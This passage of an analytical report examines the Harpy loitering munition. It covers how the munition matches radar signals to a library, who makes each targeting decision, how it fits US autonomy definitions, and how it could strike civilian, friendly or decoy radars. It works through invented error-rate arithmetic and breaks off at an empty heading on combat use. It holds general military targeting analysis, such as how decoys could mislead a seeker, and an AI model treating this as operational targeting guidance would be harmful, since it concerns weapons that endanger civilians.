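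Harpy's near-vertical dive also suggests that it can detect when it is almost above a radar, perhaps by measuring the source's angle below the horizontal. From 15,000 feet, that angle is only about 3 degrees for a radar 100 km away, but about 42 degrees for one 5 km away. To dive steeply on the distant radar, Harpy would first have to fly towards it for about half an hour at 185 km/h. Defense Update and The Aviationist do not describe such an approach, or how far Harpy would leave its circling pattern to make one. This is speculation, but if IAI programmed Harpy to attack only when the source was already almost underneath, the steep dive would roughly limit how far away a target could be.

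None of the sources mentions Harpy checking an emitter's position before diving. Palladyne AI advertises that the seeker can "locate" frequencies, but this may only mean that it finds signals on the radio spectrum. IAI advertises that a crew can launch Harpy without knowing where the target is. In that case, the munition cannot compare the emitter's position with known coordinates and could only check whether the emitter was inside a larger boundary.

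A weapon of Harpy's size may well be able to check an emitter's position. *AE-4500 Auto ESM Features & Benefits*, a brochure from the American defence company SNC, advertises a system that identifies radio emitters, calculates their positions and has flown on small drones. But SNC's system is for gathering and analysing signals, while Harpy destroys its seeker in every successful attack, so IAI has more reason to keep the seeker simple. IAI publishes so little about the seeker that the lack of any mention of a position check is only weak evidence that Harpy doesn't have one.

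### What about radars missing from the library?

Harpy will probably encounter radars that are not in its library. If it compares signals with stored ranges, it should ignore these radars unless their signals happen to fit an entry, as the weather radar's did.

Many neural networks in other recognition systems are trained to choose among a fixed list of radar types, with no option for "none of these". Such a network may assign an unfamiliar signal to the most similar type on its list. *The Intelligent Evolution of Radar Signal Deinterleaving* warns that this can lead to "catastrophic misjudgments". Researchers therefore work on open-set recognition, in which a system must identify the types it was trained on and reject everything else.

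Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in the journal *Radioengineering*, examined this with three individual radars. They trained each system on two of the radars and then tested it on all three. The table shows the results averaged over four frequencies.

| Method | Known radars identified correctly | Unknown radar wrongly accepted as known |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed confidence threshold | 90.1% | 33.2% |
| Prototype learning | 90.2% | 23.4% |
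| Reciprocal points | 90.4% | 18.4% |
| Xu and colleagues' method | 91.8% | 12.4% |

The simplest method rejects a signal when the network's confidence falls below a fixed level. It accepted the unknown radar a third of the time. The proposed method sets a separate threshold for each known radar and trains the network to keep signals from the same radar close together, which leaves more room for unfamiliar ones. It still accepted the unknown radar about one time in eight, and its error rate ranged from under 5% at one frequency to 23% at another.

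Three radars are too few to predict how the method would perform against the range of radars a munition might meet. The unknown radar also had a slightly shorter pulse than the two known ones (8.7 µs against 9.8 µs), which may have made it easier to reject. In a separate test, the researchers trained their network to tell the three radars apart at one frequency, then tested it at the others. Its accuracy fell from 98.6% to between 65% and 90%, so even a familiar radar can be hard to recognise when it changes frequency.

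Other studies report better figures, but on easier or less relevant problems. *Identification of Radar Signals from the Spectrogram with Open-Set Deep Learning* (Scholl, 2025) describes a network that identified 50 radar emitters with 97% accuracy, and investigates two techniques for detecting emitters absent from the training data. The network used spectrograms, which show how a signal's frequencies change over time, so it did not need to measure separate pulses. Pan and colleagues detected unfamiliar transmitters with over 94% accuracy, but these were aircraft transponders, which all use one frequency and a standard message format.

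Some of these methods could in principle reject the weather radar in the example. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the network distinguished two radars with identical frequencies, pulse lengths and pulse intervals by finer details of their pulses. A munition that could do this would not have to treat every signal within the stored ranges as hostile.

No public evidence links any of these methods to Harpy. Both versions of the weapon are older than this research. IAI could have updated the software since then, but the only public claim that it did anything like this is on the *Harpy NG* web page, and that claim is unsupported.

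## Which targeting decisions do people make, and which does Harpy make alone?

The people who use Harpy make their targeting decisions before launch. After that, as far as public sources show, they cannot intervene. The table divides the process into ten decisions. Where it lists Harpy, the munition applies rules that people wrote in advance without knowing which radar would trigger them.

| Decision | Who makes it | What public sources support |
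|---|---|---|
| Whether to attack at all | People | Documented: a crew launches each munition. No source describes a recall. |
| Which types of radar to attack | People | Documented: Harpy carries a preloaded emitter library. Unknown: who writes it. |
| Where to search | People | Documented: the crew program the route and search area. Unknown: whether Harpy can attack outside that area. |
| When to search | People | Inferred: the crew choose the launch time, and fuel limits how long the search can last. |
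| How many munitions to send | People | Inferred: the crew program each munition separately, so they can choose how many to launch. |
| Which target has priority | Harpy | Documented: Defense Update reports that Harpy prioritises threats. Unknown: the rule it applies and who sets it. |
| Which individual radar to attack | Harpy | Documented: Defense Update and The Aviationist describe Harpy attacking after a match, with no operator's approval. |
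| When to dive | Harpy | Documented: the dive follows a match. Unknown: how long Harpy checks the signal first. |
| Whether to break off | Harpy | Documented: Harpy can abort if the radar stops transmitting. Unknown: whether anything else makes it abort. |
| What to do if no target appears | People | Documented: the crew set this in advance. Unknown: what the NG's "secondary target" can be. |

Several groups probably share the choice of which radar types Harpy attacks. Engineers decide which features of a signal the seeker measures, analysts describe foreign radars, and someone decides which of those radars count as hostile. The launch crew may do no more than load the result. An officer who orders a launch may therefore depend on judgments that other people made years earlier.

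Once Harpy is in the air, the crew of the radar it is attacking have the most influence over it, because they can make it abort by switching the radar off.

### Choosing an area and choosing a radar

A person sends Harpy to destroy "any enemy radars" in a chosen area and period, but the munition "chooses the specific radar it destroys". This description comes from *Army of None* by Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who helped develop the US military's first policies on autonomy, and is quoted by Crichton (2018) in *In Army of None, a field guide to the coming world*.

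This is a good summary except for the word "enemy". A match does not reveal who owns the radar, so the person decides to destroy a radar that matches the library, assuming that any such radar in the area belongs to the enemy. If only the enemy operates those types within Harpy's reach, the two descriptions cover the same radars.

Choosing the search area is a serious decision that requires information about where targets are likely to be. Scharre, in *Autonomy, "Killer Robots," and Human Control in the Use of Force*, gives the example of the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which the US Navy had in the 1980s for attacking Soviet ships beyond the horizon. The missile could search a wide area by itself, but the Navy's ships had no good way of knowing where the Soviet ships were likely to be, so officers did not know where to fire it. Naval officers told Scharre that the Navy withdrew the missile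 in the 1990s because nobody had properly understood how to use it, though this account is anecdotal.

Harpy's users need some reason to think that hostile radars are in the area, even though IAI advertises that users need not know where the target is. They also need to know what else is in the area, which IAI doesn't mention in the advertisement.

### How is this different from firing a missile at a radar?

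Anti-radiation missiles also home on radar signals without help, and operators cannot recall most of them after launch either. Harpy is usually compared with one of these, the American High-speed Anti-Radiation Missile (HARM). In a typical HARM attack, an aircraft's sensors detect a radar, and the crew judge that it is hostile and fire at it. The missile then steers itself, but if it works as planned, it destroys the radar the crew chose.

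Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, explain the difference mainly through flight time. HARM has a maximum range of about 90 km and a top speed of more than 1,200 km/h, so it stays in the air for about four and a half minutes. If no radar is transmitting in front of it, the missile soon runs out of fuel and is wasted, so the crew need to know about a particular radar before they fire.

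Scharre and Horowitz report at least 2.7 hours for Harpy, which is 36 times as long. StrategyPage reports six hours, which would be 80 times as long. Harpy can use this time to look for a radar that nobody has found yet. The extra time also makes the crew's information less reliable, because a radar that was far from the area at launch could arrive before Harpy leaves.

The important difference between a loitering munition such as Harpy and a homing missile is what the person launching the weapon has to know. Scharre and Horowitz point out that a loitering munition's sensor and software may be no more sophisticated than a homing missile's.

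Scharre and Horowitz reject the argument that a homing missile also "selects" its target because its seeker picks out one signal and ignores others. By that definition, they argue, autonomous weapons would be more than 70 years old. Germany's Wren torpedo of the Second World War ran straight for 400 metres and then steered towards the sound of a ship's propeller. But submarine crews fired it at a ship they had already found, and the torpedo corrected their aim.

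The contrast is less clear when a missile flies to a chosen point and only then switches on its seeker, instead of locking on to its target before launch. Such a missile has no data on the particular target, and the crew have to time and aim the shot so that nothing else is in the seeker's view.

Accounts of HARM commonly describe a "pre-briefed" mode, in which the crew fire towards a place where they expect a radar and the missile homes on it if it starts transmitting. Britain's ALARM missile could climb, open a parachute and wait for a radar to come back on. In both cases the radar may be silent when the crew fire, but they usually have a particular radar or site in mind, and the missile can wait only minutes.

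Users could also use Harpy much like a missile, by sending it to a small area around one known radar with only that radar type in its library. A person would then, in practice, have chosen the target, provided that no similar radar was within reach. Public sources do not show whether or how often armed forces use Harpy this way.

Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* likens anti-radar loitering munitions to airborne mines, because they wait for something with the right characteristics to set them off. The comparison fits the trigger better than the location. People who lay a mine may not know who will set it off, but they know roughly where it will explode, whereas the people who launch Harpy may know neither the target nor its location. Harpy is also gone within hours, while a mine can remain dangerous for decades.

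### Does Harpy meet the US definition of an autonomous weapon?

There is no internationally agreed definition of an autonomous weapon, so discussions often rely on the American one, from the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets on its own after activation. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

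Harpy's classification therefore depends on whether loading an emitter library counts as selecting a target. Under the directive's glossary, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a particular model of tank is not. An emitter library describes types of radar, which are like models of tank, so the person who loads it chooses a class of targets and Harpy selects the individual one. By this definition, Harpy is fairly clearly an autonomous weapon.

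Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026, is slightly more cautious, saying that Harpy "arguably" qualifies. It also shows that what counts as a specific target group can be unclear. If a brigade sends drones to attack a formation of tanks and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive, it is uncertain whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks that seem to come from that formation.

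A similar problem could arise with Harpy. A commander who knows that an enemy unit has four radars in a valley might send Harpys to destroy those four. The radars seem to be a specific target group, at least until one of them leaves or someone else's radar arrives. But even if a commander uses Harpy this narrowly, it still meets the definition of an autonomous weapon, which depends on what the weapon can do, because it can select a radar that no operator has selected.

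Under the same directive, homing missiles that lock on after launch count as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that make it likely that only the intended targets will be in the seeker's view. Classifying a weapon therefore requires a judgment about probability and depends partly on how people use it.

Meeting the definition does not make a weapon illegal or forbidden under US policy. Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a "human in the loop" or prohibit any type of autonomous weapon. In Horowitz's example, a commander authorises an attack and an operator launches a missile that finds its own target and that nobody can stop. Horowitz considers this human judgment because accountable people decided to use the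 weapon. Horowitz does not discuss Harpy, but the reasoning seems to apply to it.

The classification could still have practical effects if the US military buys Harpy through Palladyne AI. Under the 2023 directive, three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. Certain supervised defensive weapons and certain non-lethal weapons are exempt, but Harpy fits neither group. It would presumably need at least the approval before fielding, unless the deputy secretary of defense waived it for an urgent military need.

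Reviewers would also have to consider the Department of Defense's requirement that testing give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its attacks within limits of place and time that match the commander's intentions. If the weapon can't, it must end the attack or get more input from an operator. Harpy has no publicly known way to request operator input. It would therefore be important for an American buyer to know whether Harpy can attack a radar outside its search area, but IAI has not publicly said whether it can.

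The Pentagon may have changed these rules without publishing the new version. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. No revised text appears to have been made public by early December 2026, which leaves the January 2023 version as the latest available. The directive binds only the US Defense Department, not IAI or other countries that use Harpy.

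### Is Harpy just automatic?

Some analysts think "autonomous" is the wrong word for a weapon that follows fixed rules. Federico Borsari argues this in an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis. He defines an automatic weapon as one that performs set functions against set categories of target and cannot depart from them. An autonomous weapon, by his definition, senses its surroundings and adapts, so the same input can lead to different results. Borsari classes HARM as automatic.

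Borsari argues that Harpy cannot learn or change the rules of its mission, and that its behaviour "remains predictable in nature" because it attacks only within an area and a range of frequencies that a person has chosen. Borsari accepts that it could still cause collateral damage. IAI has not confirmed that Harpy rejects radars outside the search area, which makes that part of the argument less certain.

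One advantage of fixed rules is that engineers can test them by playing recorded signals to a seeker and seeing which ones produce a match. The results remain useful until someone changes the software or the library, whereas a weapon that kept learning in the field might behave differently from the one its engineers had tested. Harpy also cannot start attacking trucks or people during a mission, because it has no sensor that could find them.

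Scharre accepts that complexity matters, because complex machines are harder to understand and their failures are harder to foresee, but sees two problems with making it part of the definition. Nobody knows how complex a machine must be to meet it, and people tend to change the threshold. Once a computer can play chess, they often decide that chess never required intelligence. A military could similarly keep adding functions to its weapons without ever admitting that it had given up control over targets.

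Simple weapons can also go wrong. Scharre mentions the American Patriot air-defence system, which most people would call automated rather than autonomous. In 2003 it shot down friendly aircraft in two incidents, killing the pilots. The causes were complicated, but a major one was that people did not fully understand how the system worked.

Scharre and Borsari use different terms, but they disagree less than those terms suggest. Scharre also writes that no weapon then in use was autonomous in the sense of learning or directing itself, and that such weapons were at most automatic or automated. Scharre and Horowitz distinguish a machine's complexity from its relationship with the people who control it and from the task it performs. Harpy can be a simple machine and still select targets without supervision. It is reasonable to call it automatic when describing its complexity and autonomous when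 describing its relationship to human control, but only the second description indicates whether a person or the weapon chose the radar.

Even people who know the rules Harpy follows may not be able to predict which radar it will attack. Suppose it attacks the first radar it finds that matches its library, and two matching radars of the same model are within reach. One belongs to an enemy battery whose crew, fearing an attack, transmit for only five minutes in every hour. The other belongs to a neutral country that leaves it on all day. Harpy would probably attack the neutral country's radar.

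If Harpy arrives at a random moment, there is an 11 in 12 chance (55 ÷ 60) that the enemy radar is off and Harpy will attack the neutral one. If both are on, it could attack either. Because the rule is fixed, a planner who knew about both radars could have foreseen the problem. But if the planner knew only about the enemy radar, they would expect Harpy to destroy it or find nothing, and would be wrong at least 11 times out of 12.

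These numbers are invented, and IAI has not revealed whether Harpy attacks the first match. But under any rule that relies on the signals present, the target depends on which radars are there and when their crews switch them on. Borsari's argument is strongest when the attacker knows about every matching radar within reach, and much weaker when the attacker hasn't found them all, which is when Harpy is most useful.

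There is no good public evidence that Harpy uses machine learning to select targets. Neither IAI's brochure nor its product page mentions it. The *Harpy NG* web page makes the unsupported claim about artificial intelligence and also describes the seeker as an AESA radar. AESA radars normally transmit, but Harpy's seeker only receives.

Harpy's rules could stay fixed even if it used machine learning. If engineers train a neural network and then stop changing it, it can give the same answer every time it receives the same signal. But it would be harder to predict which unfamiliar signals the network would accept, because engineers cannot read its rules as they could read a list of frequencies and pulse lengths.

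### Does any version have an operator?

Public sources differ on whether the Harpy NG has a mode with an operator as well as an autonomous one. Boulanin and Verbruggen's 2017 report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute describes both. IAI's current brochure and product page call Harpy fully autonomous and mention no mode with an operator.

The brochure's cover reads only "HARPY", but IAI named the file "MSL HARPY NG Brochure", so the brochure probably describes the NG. IAI advertises operator control for Mini Harpy, so it would probably mention operator control for the NG if it offered it.

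Boulanin and Verbruggen may have confused the NG with Harop, which has the same airframe but has an operator. Or IAI may have offered some customers a communications link that it does not advertise, which would fit the uncertain communications range in Voskuijl's database. Boulanin and Verbruggen may have learned of such a link in their background interviews.

Both accounts could be true. A weapon that can operate fully autonomously may also have a mode in which it doesn't, and "fully autonomous" is partly a sales term. Just Security warns that defence companies often describe their products in whatever terms win contracts. It is safest to conclude that the NG can attack without an operator and that a second mode is unconfirmed.

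Adding a mode in which an operator approves the target would not change how the United States classifies the weapon, because the 2023 directive requires the same senior review for weapons that have both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. But it would matter to investigators of a strike made in that mode, because a person would have chosen the radar and they could ask what that person knew about it.

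## Which civilian or unintended radars could Harpy attack by mistake?

Harpy could attack the wrong radar even if every part worked as designed. Someone might have loaded a bad library entry or chosen the wrong search area, or a civilian radar might transmit a signal much like a hostile one. IAI's brochure does not mention civilian radars, so the causes in this table are inferred from how Harpy matches signals to its library.

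| Cause of the error | Where the fault lies | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or outdated library entry | Human preparation | Testing the library against recordings of civilian radars |
| False match | The munition's processing, within tolerances that people set | Checking more features of the signal; narrower tolerances |
| Badly drawn or outdated search area | Human preparation, or the munition's navigation if it drifts | A fresh survey just before launch; a boundary in the munition's software |
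| Friendly or neutral radar of a listed type | Human preparation, because the signal does not reveal the owner | Switching off friendly radars; keeping the search away from neutral ones |
| Decoy | The munition's processing, which the enemy has set out to fool | Finer signal measurements; other intelligence about the site |
| Correct match, but people nearby or a civilian use make the attack wrong | Human preparation, because Harpy has no sensor for either | A survey of likely radar sites; a weapon with a camera and an operator |

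### Mistakes before launch

Suppose an analyst trying to record a hostile radar records a nearby airport's radar instead and labels it hostile. Harpy would then very reliably recognise that type of airport radar as hostile. Every munition with the same library would share the fault, so launching more of them would only put more airports at risk. *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines*, a 2013 article calling for a ban on autonomous lethal targeting, makes the general point that Harpy's ability to discriminate depends on the accuracy of its database.

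An entry can also become outdated within a few years. An air force may hand an old surveillance radar to its civil aviation authority, or a neutral neighbour may buy the same model. If the enemy changes a radar's signal, Harpy misses it, and analysts may respond by widening the entry, which makes it match more unrelated radars.

Engineers could catch many of these errors by playing recordings of civilian radar signals into a seeker loaded with the new library and checking for matches. However, the test would not cover radars missing from the recordings, and a country that has spent years recording its enemy's air defences may not have recorded a neighbouring country's weather radars.

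The search area can be wrong from the start because of a mistyped coordinate or an old map, or it can become wrong during the flight. A merchant ship sailing at 20 knots covers about 220 km in six hours, so a ship far outside the area at launch could be in the middle of it before Harpy runs out of fuel. Harpy's navigation may also drift. A check just before launch could reveal the mistyped coordinate, but it would not reveal the drift and might not reveal the ship.

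A software boundary could stop Harpy from attacking distant radars. The closest public description of such a limit is from Defense Update, which wrote in 2016 that the NG engages emitters "in an area of responsibility assigned to it". However, the phrase may only mean the area where the crew sends the munition. Any drift in Harpy's navigation would also move the boundary by the same distance.

### Which civilian radars can the seeker detect?

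FlightGlobal's *IAI reveals new family of loitering munitions* reports that the original Harpy covers 2–18 GHz and the Harpy NG covers 0.8–18 GHz. The article quotes an IAI marketing director, so the company may have supplied the figures.

The table compares this coverage with the frequencies of civilian radars. The figures for ground-based aviation radars and for ships' radars around 3 GHz come from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio use (ITU 2007 and ITU 2006, respectively). The American figures come from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which manages the US government's use of radio, in its *Spectrum Compendium* (2021) and a table of frequency allocations (NTIA 2014). The European weather band comes from *Recommendation on C-BAND radars* (2017) by EUMETNET, a network of European weather services. The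 figures around 9.4 GHz are common textbook values.

| Civilian radar | Usual frequencies | Original Harpy (2–18 GHz) | Harpy NG (0.8–18 GHz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-based aviation radars in the lower band | 1,300–1,350 MHz | Outside | Inside |
| Airport surveillance radars, United States | 2,700–2,900 MHz | Inside | Inside |
| Weather radars, United States | 2,700–2,900 MHz, with some at 2,900–3,000 MHz | Inside | Inside |
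| Weather radars, Europe | 5,600–5,650 MHz | Inside | Inside |
| Ships' radars | 2,900–3,100 MHz, or about 9,400 MHz | Inside | Inside |
| Airliners' weather radars | About 9,300–9,500 MHz | Inside | Inside |

Although frequency allocations differ between countries, military radars use many of the same frequencies as civilian ones. Harpy's users therefore could not protect civilian radars just by making it ignore certain bands, because it would then ignore many hostile radars as well. In the United States, government radars at 2,900–3,100, 5,350–5,650 and 9,300–9,500 MHz are mainly military, according to NTIA. The second of these bands would include all the frequencies used by Europe's weather radars. ITU lists ship, aviation, weather and other radars together at 2,900–3,100 MHz. ITU's *Characteristics of non-meteorological radiolocation radars* (2015) supplies data for studying how aviation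 radars, including those at airports, can share 2,700–2,900 MHz with other kinds.

Harpy can detect a radar that transmits within its seeker's frequency coverage, but that radar does not necessarily match a target. If frequency alone were enough, Harpy could also attack Wi-Fi routers. EUMETNET notes that a world radio conference in 2003 opened 5,150–5,350 and 5,470–5,725 MHz to wireless networks, and the seeker covers these frequencies.

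A library entry accepts a much narrower range of frequencies than the seeker covers. An entry for 5,400 to 5,600 MHz, for example, spans about 1% of the original Harpy's 16,000 MHz, and the signal may also have to match the entry's other features. But radars are concentrated in a few bands, so an unrelated radar is more likely to fall inside an entry's frequency range than it would be if radars were spread evenly across the spectrum.

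Defense Update explains that IAI widened the NG's coverage because modern target-acquisition and fire-control radars had moved to lower frequencies. The wider coverage also lets the NG detect aviation radars at 1,300–1,350 MHz, which the original Harpy could not. Many radars in that band are powerful, have long range and transmit all day, so their signals are among the easiest to find.

Airliners' weather radars are probably the least likely to be hit. An airliner cruises at about 900 km/h, more than twice Harpy's reported top speed, and several kilometres above Harpy's reported ceiling. Harpy might detect the radar signal and even match it to one in its library, but could not catch the aircraft. Ships are much more exposed because they move slowly and usually keep their radars on while under way.

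The *Harpy NG* web page names no author or source for its claim that the NG can tell weather radars from military ones.

### How often would a match be false?

Even a low error rate can make a significant share of Harpy's matches false if most of the emitters within reach are not hostile. Suppose Harpy can detect 4 hostile radars and 40 other emitters, and that it matches each hostile radar 95% of the time and wrongly matches each of the others 2% of the time. On average, it would make 3.8 correct matches and 0.8 false ones, so about 17% of its matches would be false. These numbers are invented because IAI publishes no error rates.

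On average, Harpy would make 4 × 0.95 = 3.8 correct matches and 40 × 0.02 = 0.8 false ones. The false share is:

0.8 ÷ (3.8 + 0.8) ≈ 17%

About one match in six would be false. If only one hostile radar is transmitting, there would be an average of 0.95 correct matches and still 0.8 false ones, so about 46% of matches would be false.

| Emitters transmitting | Correct matches | False matches | Share of matches that are false |
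|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hostile, 40 other | 3.8 | 0.8 | 17% |
| 1 hostile, 40 other | 0.95 | 0.8 | 46% |
| 0 hostile, 40 other | 0 | 0.8 | 100% |
| 4 hostile, 4 other | 3.8 | 0.08 | 2% |

Harpy is meant to make hostile crews switch off their radars, but the more of them that do, the larger the share of the remaining matches that are false. Destroying the radars has the same effect. If an attacker sends ten Harpys and the first four destroy all four hostile radars, the other six can match only the 40 other emitters. If each emitter has an independent 2% chance of matching, there is a 55% chance that at least one would (1 − 0.98⁴⁰).

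The bottom row of the table suggests that the choice of search area can matter as much as the quality of the seeker. Searching an area with 4 other emitters instead of 40 cuts the false share from 17% to 2%. Engineers would have to make false matches ten times rarer to get the same reduction from a better seeker. This comparison assumes that Harpy ignores signals from outside the search area, which nobody has confirmed.

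A single bad library entry could undo much of that. If one of the 40 other emitters is an airport radar and an analyst has mislabelled it as hostile, Harpy would match it 95% of the time instead of 2%. The share of matches that are false would rise from 17% to 31%.

The calculation assumes that all the emitters are transmitting and within reach, and that Harpy compares each one once. It also treats the 40 other emitters as equally likely to cause a false match, which is unrealistic. A ship's radar unlike anything in the library might never match, while a weather radar that fits an entry might match nearly every time. In that case, a 2% rate means about one unrelated radar in fifty is always at risk.

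If each comparison carried an independent 2% risk of a false match, an emitter that Harpy checked ten times would have an 18% chance of matching at least once, so a longer search would be more dangerous. If the same one radar in fifty matched every time, further checks would add little risk but would not correct the error. Several munitions with the same library could all attack that radar.

The result is a share of matches rather than attacks. Harpy can attack only once, and the match it attacks depends on its priority rule and which signal it finds first.

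The real error rates could be lower or higher than these. If Harpy wrongly accepted other emitters 12% of the time, as the best method did in the small experiment by Xu and colleagues, 56% of the matches in the first example would be false.

### Friendly radars and decoys

Harpy could also destroy a radar that belongs to the side that launched it. India and China both use Harpy, and both have bought the Russian S-400 air-defence system. If an Indian crew loaded the signals of the S-400's radars into Harpy's library to attack Chinese batteries, Harpy could also match the signals from India's own S-400 radars, unless the two countries' versions transmit differently.

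An attacker could switch off its own radars of that type while Harpys are in the air, but it would give up some of its air defence for hours. It cannot switch off a neutral country's radars. The neutral crew probably don't know Harpy is nearby, so they would have no reason to stop transmitting.

Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics who has long campaigned against autonomous weapons, writes in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012) that Harpy checks whether a radar is friendly and attacks if it is not. *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines* contains nearly the same description.

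Harpy would be far more dangerous to civilians if it carried only a list of friendly radars, because it would attack any radar not on the list. With a list of hostile radars, it ignores unlisted radars unless their signals happen to match an entry. If 40 non-hostile emitters were within reach and the friendly list included 30 of them, Harpy would treat the other 10 as targets, including any weather radar missing from the list.

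Sharkey gives no source for the description, and both detailed press accounts describe a list of threats instead, so a hostile list is much more likely. Harpy could in principle carry both lists and use the friendly one as an extra check, but no public source describes this. The check would not help India protect its S-400s, because the same signal would be on both lists.

Decoy transmitters exploit the same weakness on purpose by imitating a radar to draw attacks away from it. Harpy relies only on the signal, so a good enough copy should match. No public source explains how Harpy deals with decoys.

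A decoy could also pull Harpy off course without drawing it all the way to the decoy. If a decoy and a real radar are transmitting 200 m apart, they are only about 1 degree apart when seen from 10 km away, and a seeker with an error of a degree or two could not separate them. Harpy might then steer towards a point between them. From 1 km away, they are about 11 degrees apart and should be easy to separate, but by then Harpy has little time to correct its dive.

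A Harpy that attacks a decoy may harm nobody, but it endangers anyone or anything next to the decoy or between the decoy and the radar. The people who launch Harpy cannot plan for that risk if they don't know the decoy exists.

### What if the radar is on a school?

Harpy can match a radar correctly and still attack a target it should not. Sharkey's best-known objection to Harpy, as worded in the 2012 article in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, is that it cannot tell whether a radar is "on an anti-aircraft station or on the roof of a school". Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) reports the objection in a footnote, citing a telephone interview with Sharkey on 6 September 2012. *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines* added a hospital to the example a year later.

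Human Rights Watch refers to a radar that an enemy force has placed on a school, while Sharkey's article does not specify whose radar it is. This difference matters because if it is a weather radar, Harpy has made a false match that a better seeker or library might have prevented. But if it is an enemy air-defence radar, Harpy has found what its users sent it to find, and even a perfect seeker would not detect the children underneath.

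Air-defence radars have distinctive signals, and a school is unlikely to have a radar with a similar one. Harpy is therefore unlikely to attack a school because of the school's own radar, at least if the entries in its library of target signals are narrow. It could still hit a school that has an enemy radar on its roof.

Air-defence radars often stand apart from other buildings. Their crews prefer hills and open ground, which give a clear view of the horizon, and they have reasons to keep the public away from a powerful antenna and the missiles around it. If the search area is a stretch of desert with a few military sites, planners can reasonably expect that hardly anyone except soldiers will be near a matching radar.

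The strength of this reply depends on where Harpy is used. A tall roof also has a clear view, and a crew can park a truck-mounted radar next to an apartment block, and may even prefer to if it fears attack. There is no public data on how close air-defence radars usually are to civilians in the places where armed forces have used Harpy. Part of Sharkey's point also still stands, because the reply relies on people choosing a suitable area and not on anything Harpy can detect.

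Three years earlier, Sharkey (2009) made a similar argument in *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality* about the BLU-108, an American submunition. It releases four small warheads, each with sensors that detect hot objects of a certain height. The sensors cannot distinguish a military lorry from a bus. Sharkey argues that only accurate human judgement about where to drop the weapon keeps its use lawful.

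The same argument applies to Harpy, but the judgement is harder. Sharkey says the BLU-108 can reach targets within a radius of 820 feet (250 m). A search area with a radius of 20 km covers 1,257 square kilometres, which is 6,400 times as large. A planner might be able to check every building in the smaller area, but not in the larger one. For Harpy, the planner would need to check only the places where a matching radar might be. That list is much shorter if the radars are already known, but IAI advertises Harpy for cases where they are not.

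Sharkey also worries about weapons that can look for a target again after losing it. If a targeted truck overtook a school bus, such a weapon might lock on to the bus. Harpy carries a similar risk when it aborts an attack, because the next radar that matches may be somewhere the planners never considered.

*Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (Kayser, 2021), a paper for the campaign Stop Killer Robots, shares the concern about populated areas. It points out that navies and air forces first used weapons with autonomous targeting at sea and in the air, where there are fewer things to confuse with a target. Loitering munitions that strike on land do so where there are many civilians, and it is uncertain where and when they will attack. Kayser gives this as the reason why many of these weapons reportedly need an operator's approval.

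Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, recommend that states keep autonomous loitering munitions out of populated areas and use them only against objects that are military by nature. The ban on populated areas would deal with most versions of the school problem. The limit on targets would keep civilian types of radar out of the library, but Harpy would still attack a weather radar whose signal matched a military entry.

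*A next generation protective emblem* describes marking protected buildings with radio signals and radar beacons, and sending hospitals' GPS positions to the warring parties. The markings would work only if Harpy could recognise them, and no public source suggests that it can. Sending the positions seems more useful, because planners could draw the search area to avoid the hospitals.

An attack can also harm civilians who are nowhere near the radar. The US Federal Aviation Administration and the Department of Defense both operate airport surveillance radars at 2,700–2,900 MHz, according to NTIA. These radars track aircraft whether or not they identify themselves, and also monitor the weather. Many other countries have radars that serve both military and civilian users. Destroying one might be lawful in some circumstances, but air traffic controllers could suddenly lose some of their radar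 data on the airliners overhead.

### Where do unused Harpys come down?

Harpy can also hurt people without attacking a radar, because a munition that finds no target must still come down. *The Juridical Landscape of Countering Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, from JAPCC, a NATO-accredited air power centre, describes Harpy as returning home in that case, but IAI did not design production Harpys to land. According to the more credible accounts, including Ynetnews's, it destroys itself or crashes in an area chosen before launch.

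If Harpy deters radar crews from transmitting, most of the munitions may end their flights this way. An attacker could launch all 36 munitions of an NG battery, suppress every radar in the area without hitting any, and then have to dispose of them all.

The danger from each Harpy depends mostly on its warhead. A Harpy NG weighing 160 kg and flying at 120 km/h has about 90 kilojoules of kinetic energy, roughly as much as a one-tonne car at 48 km/h. The impact could easily kill someone, but only if the Harpy hit or nearly hit them. If the 15 kg warhead releases as much energy per kilogram as TNT, its explosion would release about 700 times the Harpy's kinetic energy. If the warhead does not explode in a planned crash, it may remain live on the ground, where someone could find it.

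If the warhead does explode and its fragments are dangerous within 50 m (an invented figure), an average of 0.08 people would be within that distance in farmland with 10 people per square kilometre, and 39 in a town with 5,000 per square kilometre. For 36 munitions over farmland, the total would be nearly three people. Buildings would protect some of the people within range, and a crew could put far fewer at risk by choosing open sea or a closed military range.

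The crew have less control over accidents. An engine failure could bring Harpy down anywhere along its route, and a navigation error could make it crash in a populated area instead of at the planned site. A route that avoids towns would reduce the danger from engine failure, though it might use fuel that Harpy needs for its search.

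## Have radar-homing weapons hit the wrong targets in practice?

There is no publicly documented case of Harpy striking a civilian, friendly or otherwise unintended radar. But confirmed Harpy strikes on particular radars are also hard to find, so the lack of known mistakes is weak evidence that the weapon is reliable. The record of anti-radiation missiles is better known and includes several hits on unintended targets.

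### Has anyone used Harpy in combat?

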